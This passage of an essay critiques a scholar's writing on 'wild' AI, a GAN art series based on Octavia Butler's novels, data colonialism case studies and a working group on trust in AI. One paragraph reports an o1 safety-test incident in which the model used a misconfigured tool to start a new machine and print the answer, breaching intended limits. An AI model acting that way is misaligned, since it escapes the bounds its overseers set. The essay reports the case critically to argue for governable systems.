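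Slaveholders treated enslaved people as machines, so comparing a machine to a maroon is risky. Coleman sees this and agrees that one can't equate a tradition of Black freedom with "mindless machines", since the maroons were running from that equation. The comparison is meant to be about movement outside a master's control.

Even so, it conflates two opposite situations. Harney and Moten's surround shelters people from the fort, whereas the surround of sensors and databases mostly belongs to companies and governments, which use it to find people. A maroon would have had good reason to fear it. Living outside control also doesn't guarantee that anyone else gets free. In 1739 a large group of Jamaican maroons made a treaty with the British that recognised their liberty and land, and in return they agreed to hand over people who escaped later.

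Coleman's remarks on control have the same ambiguity. Coleman hopes for AI "increasingly outside of a command-control scope", while AI safety researchers worry about systems that get past the limits their developers set. OpenAI's 2024 safety report on its o1 model describes an early case. In a hacking exercise, the computer that o1 was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model found a badly configured tool for managing the test machines and used it to start a new copy that printed the answer. It made a new association and also breached the intended limits, but a system can do the first without the second. AlphaGo Zero found moves that no professional would have played, but it could only place stones on a board. Coleman's definition of wild requires only surprising output. The essay blurs this distinction when it makes ungovernability a defining feature of the surround and welcomes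 Parisi's picture of a machine that "runs away from itself". Coleman does want some limits. A fellowship project called "AI Unbound", on the University of Toronto's site, rules out the military "killer robot", but enforcing that rule would require someone to govern the technology.

### Octavia Butler AI

Art is a safer place to try out wildness, and Coleman did so in *Octavia Butler AI* (OBAI), a series of machine-generated images inspired by Octavia Butler's *Xenogenesis* novels. Butler, an African American science fiction writer, published the trilogy between 1987 and 1989. Its heroine, Lilith Iyapo, wakes on a spaceship long after a nuclear war. The Oankali, an alien species that lives by trading genes, have rescued the survivors and intend to merge with them. They let humans have children only with Oankali partners, so the rescue is partly a conquest.

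Coleman presented the connection in a public conversation at the University of Michigan with Lisa Nakamura and André Brock, who both study race and digital media. The abstract, in the Digital Studies Institute's *Octavia Butler AI*, repeats the 2021 call for wilder AI almost word for word, but adds the trilogy's "alien encounters" to the debate on AI ethics as a starting point. In the Black Research Network's *Octavia Butler, aliens and more* (2023), Coleman explains that wondering about a "wild intelligence" unlike our own led to asking what it would mean to engage meaningfully with aliens.

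Coleman began with Afrofuturist pictures from the internet. Afrofuturism is a movement in art and writing that imagines Black futures, often through science fiction. Coleman then used these pictures with a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, a design that the computer scientist Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It consists of two neural networks:

- The *generator* turns a list of random numbers into an image.
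- The *discriminator* receives images from the training data and images from the generator, and gives each a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be real.

Training adjusts the two against each other. For one real and one generated image, the quantity at stake is

log D(real) + log(1 − D(generated))

where D is the discriminator's score. Adjustments to the discriminator push this number up and adjustments to the generator push it down. If the discriminator gives the real image 0.9 and the generated one 0.2, the total is about −0.33. If the generator improves until both images get 0.5, the total is about −1.39, and the discriminator is doing no better than a coin toss.

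The Black Research Network describes three series. The *Alice* series merges a Black feminine figure with non-human ones in soft lines like an oil painting's, and Coleman later made oil paintings too. The *Oceanic* series uses the same model with sea creatures and vivid colours. *BPP*, named for the Black Panther Party, arranges images in groups, and its model produced landscapes with historical figures blended into them.

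The works were shown in Toronto for three days in November 2023. At the opening, according to the student newspaper The Varsity, the technoscience scholar Michelle Murphy compared AI to Butler's aliens, the Oankali, with a phrase from the novels that an Oankali uses about humans, "horror and beauty in rare combination". Murphy thought people might work both with and against AI toward freer futures, though liberation is not an inherent goal of the technology. The exhibition was then due to travel to Germany. In April 2024 Coleman joined a panel on AI and creativity. The Whitney Museum's *Hand In Hand* (2024) describes the panel as also covering the technology's corporate structures and blind spots.

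The accompanying book, K Verlag's *Reality Was Whatever Happened*, has contributions from Murphy, the physicist Lee Smolin, the architect Mitch McEwen and the artist JJJJJerome Ellis. It opens with a conversation between Coleman and the philosopher Etienne Turpin, the publisher's general editor. K Verlag describes this as a discussion of how artists work with AI that also frames the project's ethical and aesthetic stakes.

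The University of Toronto's exhibition announcement, *Reality was Whatever Happened*, makes the bolder claim that generative modelling, unsupervised learning and curated data sets "escape the regime of classification". This is hard to accept because a GAN's discriminator is a classifier with two categories, real and generated, and the training program attaches those labels automatically. Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that, under ideal conditions, training ends when the generator's images have the same distribution as the training images, so a perfect GAN would reproduce the data that Coleman wants to get away from.

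Real GANs fall short of that, and they can also blend images. An artist who gradually changes the generator's random numbers from one list to another gets a series of intermediate images, so a woman may turn into an octopus in small steps, through figures that were not in any collection. In an interview with Diffractions Collective, the digital humanities scholar Fabian Offert calls image generators "engines of interpolation", useful only to someone who already has a good idea of what the data contain. That description fits the *Alice* pictures fairly well, since they are new images made from material that Coleman knew and had chosen.

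Other artists value GANs for the same reason. TIME's *Linda Dounia Rebeiz* profiles a Senegalese artist who asked OpenAI's image generator DALL-E for buildings in Dakar and got squat, decrepit blocks with peeling paint. Rewording the request did not help, and Rebeiz now works mostly with GANs. OpenAI had announced a technique in July 2022 to make DALL-E show more diverse people. Users soon found signs that the system was adding words such as "black" or "female" to their requests, which turned up on placards in the pictures. Coleman criticizes this sort of patching, and an artist can avoid it by training a small model on pictures she chooses. But this gives her more control over the model, which is nearly the opposite of letting it run wild.

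Coleman calls OBAI experimental, but it has no comparison model. Coleman chose the source pictures and made the series from the results, so the images' strangeness could come from the Afrofuturist artists, the network or Coleman's choices. One test would be to train the same GAN on ordinary portraits and have someone select images from both models without knowing which was which. If only the Afrofuturist model produced figures that unsettle the usual categories, the strangeness would be mostly due to the data. OBAI does show that a person with a collection of pictures and a purpose can get a generator to make images that DALL-E's users were unlikely to see. It is the closest Coleman has come to trying the Fanon suggestion, using pictures instead of books.

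## Who builds AI and who bears its harms: data colonialism and trust

The source pictures for Octavia Butler AI were ones other people had posted on the internet. Companies gather training data in much the same way on a vastly larger scale, and they also collect searches, purchases, locations and faces. In *Human–Machine Communication, Artificial Intelligence, and Issues of Data Colonialism*, a chapter in a SAGE handbook, Coleman (2023) examines who loses by this. She spends much of the chapter arguing with Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who introduced the term *data colonialism* for the taking of data from human life on the model of colonial appropriation.

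### What the comparison with colonialism is for

Couldry and Mejias set out the idea of data colonialism in a 2019 article. They wanted a broader concept than *surveillance capitalism*, Shoshana Zuboff's term for a business model that profits from recording and predicting what people do. Colonial powers claimed land, minerals and other people's work as free to take, and over time they made this look natural. The proceeds helped pay for industrial capitalism. Couldry and Mejias think companies now treat social life in a similar way. When two friends chat online, companies record who wrote to whom, when and from where. That record is worth money even without the friends' names, and most people come to see handing it over as a normal part of owning a phone.

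Data colonialism differs from exploiting workers because people also produce data when they shop, walk or sleep wearing a smartwatch. Couldry and Mejias conclude that companies are appropriating life itself as well as labour. They see the United States and China as the new colonial powers, and expect the data to feed some later form of the economy.

Coleman accepts most of this and uses it to reverse the 2009 view of a tool as an extension of its user, as a cane is for a blind man. In data colonialism, Coleman writes, the person becomes an extension of the data flows. A cane would work this way if it also sent the man's route to its manufacturer.

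### Everyone's data, some people's harm

Coleman agrees that data exploitation harms everyone, but adds that "there is no universal 'we'" because the harm is so unequal. Couldry and Mejias acknowledge that data exploitation may mean very different things for different people, but Coleman finds this too focused on individuals. Differences between individuals might be a matter of luck, whereas the harms in the chapter follow divisions that empires created between peoples and races.

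Suppose a welfare office takes fingerprints from everyone who collects food rations, and the scanner fails for 2% of people whatever their background. When it fails, someone with savings buys food elsewhere that week, but someone without savings goes hungry. A theory that covers only the taking of data would not account for this difference, because the office took the same data from both people.

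Coleman finds support in "Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor" (2012), in which Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang insist that decolonisation means returning Indigenous land and life, and object to using the word for other kinds of social improvement. If colonialism happened to particular people in particular places, a version that applies to everybody leaves out most of what made it colonial. Coleman also draws on Paul Dourish and Scott Mainwaring, who in 2012 compared the designers of ubiquitous computing, which puts computers into everyday surroundings, with the botanists of Kew Gardens in London, who catalogued plants from across the British Empire. People who try to record everything can easily start to treat anything unrecorded as if it did not exist.

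Couldry and Mejias developed an answer, mostly in response to other critics. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), they compare the two colonialisms by their function, which is to appropriate resources on a huge scale, though the methods and the degree of violence differ. In their later book *Data Grab* (2024), they still count everyone among the colonised but accept that some groups bear more of the harm.

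This is a reasonable defence of the term, but it leaves most of Coleman's complaint unanswered, because a theory can mention unequal harm without explaining it. Still, a universal "we" has a practical advantage. Privacy laws such as the European Union's protect everybody, and legislators may be more willing to pass a law when their own data are at stake.

### What happened in four of the cases

Coleman cites most of the chapter's cases in only a sentence or so each, as evidence that companies and governments still test new data systems mainly on colonised and formerly colonised peoples. The details matter because the cases ended very differently.

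Aadhaar is India's national database that gives each resident a 12-digit number tied to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. The government began issuing numbers in 2010 and has enrolled more than a billion people. Coleman writes that Aadhaar particularly infringes on the rights of the poor, who often need it to claim benefits. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar measured one such effect in a randomised experiment in the state of Jharkhand, covering 15 million people who received subsidised food. Requiring a fingerprint check did not, by itself, reduce the amount of food that went missing, but it cut benefits by 10% for people who had not previously registered an Aadhaar number.

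This supports Coleman. But the same economists had found that an earlier biometric card in Andhra Pradesh made welfare payments faster and less corrupt without excluding people. Officials there could still pay people who had no card, so much of the harm seems to depend on what happens when the biometric check fails. In 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar for welfare and tax but stopped private companies from demanding it. The next year Parliament let banks and phone companies use it again for customers who agree.

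Aadhaar's colonial connection is indirect. India's own government built the system, under a co-founder of the Indian software company Infosys, but British officials in Bengal had pioneered fingerprinting as a way to identify people, starting with a handprint on a contract in 1858.

In 2018 the Chinese company CloudWalk agreed to supply Zimbabwe's government with a national face recognition system. Amy Hawkins reported in *Foreign Policy* that year that the company would also get access to images of Zimbabweans' faces, which it could use to improve its software on darker skin. Reporters documented the agreement much better than how it was carried out, and it is unclear how many images left the country. The United States put CloudWalk on a trade blacklist in 2020 over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang.

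This case complicates the hope of fixing face recognition with more diverse data, because a company wanted African faces precisely because they would probably make the technology more accurate. Zimbabweans could end up with a system that recognizes them more accurately and makes it easier for their government to track them.

In 2013, Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues published a model that used New Zealand benefit records to predict which young children would suffer abuse or neglect. Among the tenth of children with the highest scores, social workers had confirmed maltreatment for 47.8% by the age of five, so more than half had no such finding. The label the model predicts, a confirmed finding of maltreatment, is also an official's decision, as in the loan example, and families that social workers watch more closely are more likely to get one. This is a serious risk for Māori families, given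 their history with the state's child-welfare services.

Coleman writes as if the state had already automated this history, but in 2015 the social development minister, Anne Tolley, halted a trial that would have scored newborns and then waited to see which predictions came true. Tolley wrote on the proposal that children were not lab rats. A team led by Vaithianathan then built a related tool for Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which has used it since 2016 to help staff decide which reports to investigate. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found in 2022 that relying on the algorithm alone would have led to Black children being investigated at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children. Staff reduced the gap to 9 points by overruling some of the algorithm's recommendations.

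In 2012, the data company Palantir began supplying the New Orleans police with software that searched for connections between people to identify those likely to shoot someone or be shot. Palantir charged the city nothing, and members of the city council learned of the arrangement only when the journalist Ali Winston described it in *The Verge* in February 2018. The city let the agreement lapse within weeks, and the council banned predictive policing in 2020.

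These cases don't establish Coleman's claim that the main test sites are in the global South. Two of the four tools ended up in American cities, and in 2010 Facebook tested an election-day message on 61 million users in the United States. The cases are better evidence for the narrower claim about harm. The people these systems could hurt most were already poor or closely watched, and it took a minister, a journalist or a court to protect them. A bad system is likely to last longer where such protection is weak.

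### Decolonial AI

As a remedy, Coleman discusses *decolonial AI*, which Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac proposed in 2020. They want developers to identify the assumptions and biases in an existing system and then redesign it around the people most exposed to harm. Research teams would include scholars of race and data as well as engineers. Oversight and redress would be in place from the start, and developers in rich countries would learn from people in poorer ones as well as instruct them. In Jharkhand, this would have meant asking families, before any scanner was installed, what they would do when it failed, and giving them somebody to appeal to from the first day.

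Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has done something close to this. In 2018 it asked speakers of Māori to read sentences aloud, collected more than 300 hours of recordings in ten days and used them to train a speech recogniser. It has kept control of the recordings, under a licence meant to ensure that Māori benefit from any use of them. The Humanities Institute's *Decolonial AI* describes a January 2026 talk on a similar idea, with experiments in Detroit that are supposed to return the value a community creates to that community.

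If Tuck and Yang, whom Coleman cites, are right that decolonisation means giving back land, then a mixed research team is not decolonisation, and "decolonial AI" uses the word as loosely as "data colonialism" does. Te Hiku Media comes closer to their meaning, because Māori speakers keep something that an outside company might otherwise have taken. Industry insiders can change how a company builds a product, but they are also badly placed to make it give up the data its business depends on. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, and Coleman has held a visiting post at Google, which the chapter lists among the companies that hold the most data.

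Coleman describes decolonial work on data as at an early stage, with experiments in diversifying teams and in accountability for training data. Coleman takes the attention to machine bias as a sign that at least part of the field recognises the problem, but says this attention comes "without providing an answer".

Algorithmic Bias in Canada, a Toronto partnership, follows the advice about mixed teams. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *When the algorithm is wrong*, the philosopher Karina Vold founded it after noticing how few people in the field knew critical race studies or the philosophy of race. Its sponsors include Chiefs of Ontario, a First Nations organisation, and the telecoms company TELUS. Coleman is a collaborator but not one of its leads. The article also says police face recognition has failure rates of up to 35% for Black women, but that figure closely matches the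 *Gender Shades* audit, which did not test face recognition.

### A working group on trust

Since 2024 Coleman has also led work at the Schwartz Reisman Institute on what it means to trust AI. The first group had ten members, most of them early in their careers, from fields such as computer science, criminology, psychology and health policy. They disagreed even about whether the question made sense. In the institute's *SRI working group investigating the concept of trust from across disciplinary perspectives*, Rachel Katz, who studies therapy chatbots, said she didn't believe humans can trust AI at all. Leo Huang, a psychologist, was more hopeful about useful relationships with AI agents. The group planned to publish a paper by the end of that summer, but the institute did not release it until 2026.

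Coleman presented the work in progress at a roundtable in Paris on 11 February 2025, a side event of the AI Action Summit. The panel included Katharina Zügel, who introduced a voluntary certificate for AI that serves the public interest, and Matthew da Mota, who distinguished trustworthy machines from people's trust in the institutions that use them. In the Knowledge Media Design Institute's *Building Trust in AI*, Coleman calls trust "an ongoing negotiation" and says it depends more on how the public sees the people and institutions in charge than on technical reliability. The abstract of a seminar in Toronto the following month, in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Building trust in AI*, says the developer and the administrators who manage a system's use must also be trustworthy. Residents of New Orleans, for example, could not have trusted or distrusted Palantir's software, because nobody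 had told them about it, but they could reasonably distrust the city government for keeping it secret.

A much larger group met monthly from September 2025 to May 2026 and held a one-day workshop in March. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI & Trust Working Group* lists 65 members in three clusters: governance, law and rights, and communities and wellbeing. They include the security expert Bruce Schneier and employees of Meta, Cohere and Scotiabank. The institute, Canada's AI safety research programme and a private foundation fund the group.

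This team is mixed, but it does less well at learning from affected people. Nearly all the members work or study at institutions in Canada, the United States, Europe, Australia or New Zealand. One can infer little about people's backgrounds or experience from where they work, but no organisation on the list represents, for instance, welfare claimants or people the police have wrongly arrested.

### The white paper

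The 2026 white paper "Trust in Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions" compares how technical fields, the social sciences and the humanities understand trust. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, it sets out six principles for how people build, maintain and break trust, and finds that reliable performance alone is not enough to earn it. The paper defines trust as "an ongoing relational process that links system performance to social legitimacy", according to a summary that Sage Reyes shared online. Trust therefore depends on what a system does, how institutions govern it and whether it fits shared values. The paper's main practical demand is for governance that gives people legitimate grounds to rely on AI.

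The definition helps explain why a family in Jharkhand might reasonably distrust a scanner that works 98% of the time if nobody will help when it fails. It is less useful for understanding unequal harm. The group's page mentions "power dynamics" and historical experiences with authority, but not race or colonialism, and "shared values" sounds like the universal "we" that Coleman criticised in 2023. A welfare office and a claimant may share some values but not the one in dispute.

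Making trust the goal also carries a risk. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that people should want well-placed trust, which includes refusing to trust those who don't deserve it. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) makes a similar point about AI, noting that people who have experienced surveillance, discrimination or exclusion may be rational to distrust an AI system even when it complies with ethical principles.

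In a made-up example, an office uses AI to decide 1,000 claims from each of two groups, and wrongly rejects 10 people in group A and 50 in group B. Anyone may ask for a human review, which always catches the error. If half of the wrongly rejected people in each group ask for one, 5 errors remain in group A and 25 in group B. The office then runs a campaign to increase trust in the system, and afterwards only a fifth ask, so 8 errors remain in group A and 40 in group B. The campaign persuaded both groups equally well, but it left three more errors uncorrected in group A and fifteen more in group B.

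Canada's government may be heading in this direction. Abaniwonda's *AI for All Needs Assurance for All* (2026) quotes the national strategy of June 2026 as calling trust its "north star", on the grounds that Canadians will benefit from AI only if they adopt it, and will adopt it only if they trust it. *The Missing Pillar*, a Canadian Science Policy Centre editorial in the same series, objects that the strategy funds signals of trust but neglects trustworthiness. Coleman's emphasis on institutions is useful here because it directs attention to whether the office deserves trust, but only if people are free to conclude that it does not.

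### A change of view?

The trust programme looks hard to reconcile with Coleman's 2021 essay, in which she doubted that correcting AI systems after the fact could achieve much and wanted AI to be wilder. She now works with civil servants and company lawyers on accountability and standards.

Much of this reflects a different task more than a change of mind. Coleman had already accepted audits in 2021. In its call for members, the Knowledge Media Design Institute also contrasts the group's approach with work that relies on performance metrics or on "an aspirational universal ethics", and promises a "productively adversarial" method. The earlier essays share these concerns. Coleman also continued to address race. In March 2025, the same month as the trust seminar, Coleman was due to lecture at the University of British Columbia with Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at the Distributed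 AI Research Institute. The lecture's title, as given in the Allard School of Law's *The Politics of Freedom*, joins generative AI, "race as technology" and postcolonial computing, and the announcement describes digital colonialism as built into the algorithms that drive AI.

Coleman's emphasis on the question of control has changed, however. In 2021 Coleman placed hope in what AI might become outside human command. In Paris, Coleman wanted a better understanding of AI's limitations and capabilities in place of "the noise around its potential". Accountability requires that somebody can inspect a system, overrule it and switch it off, as the minister did in New Zealand and the child-welfare staff did case by case in Pennsylvania. One can consistently want wild machines in a gallery and governable ones in a welfare office. But the work on trust depends on that distinction, which the 2021 essay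 did not make.
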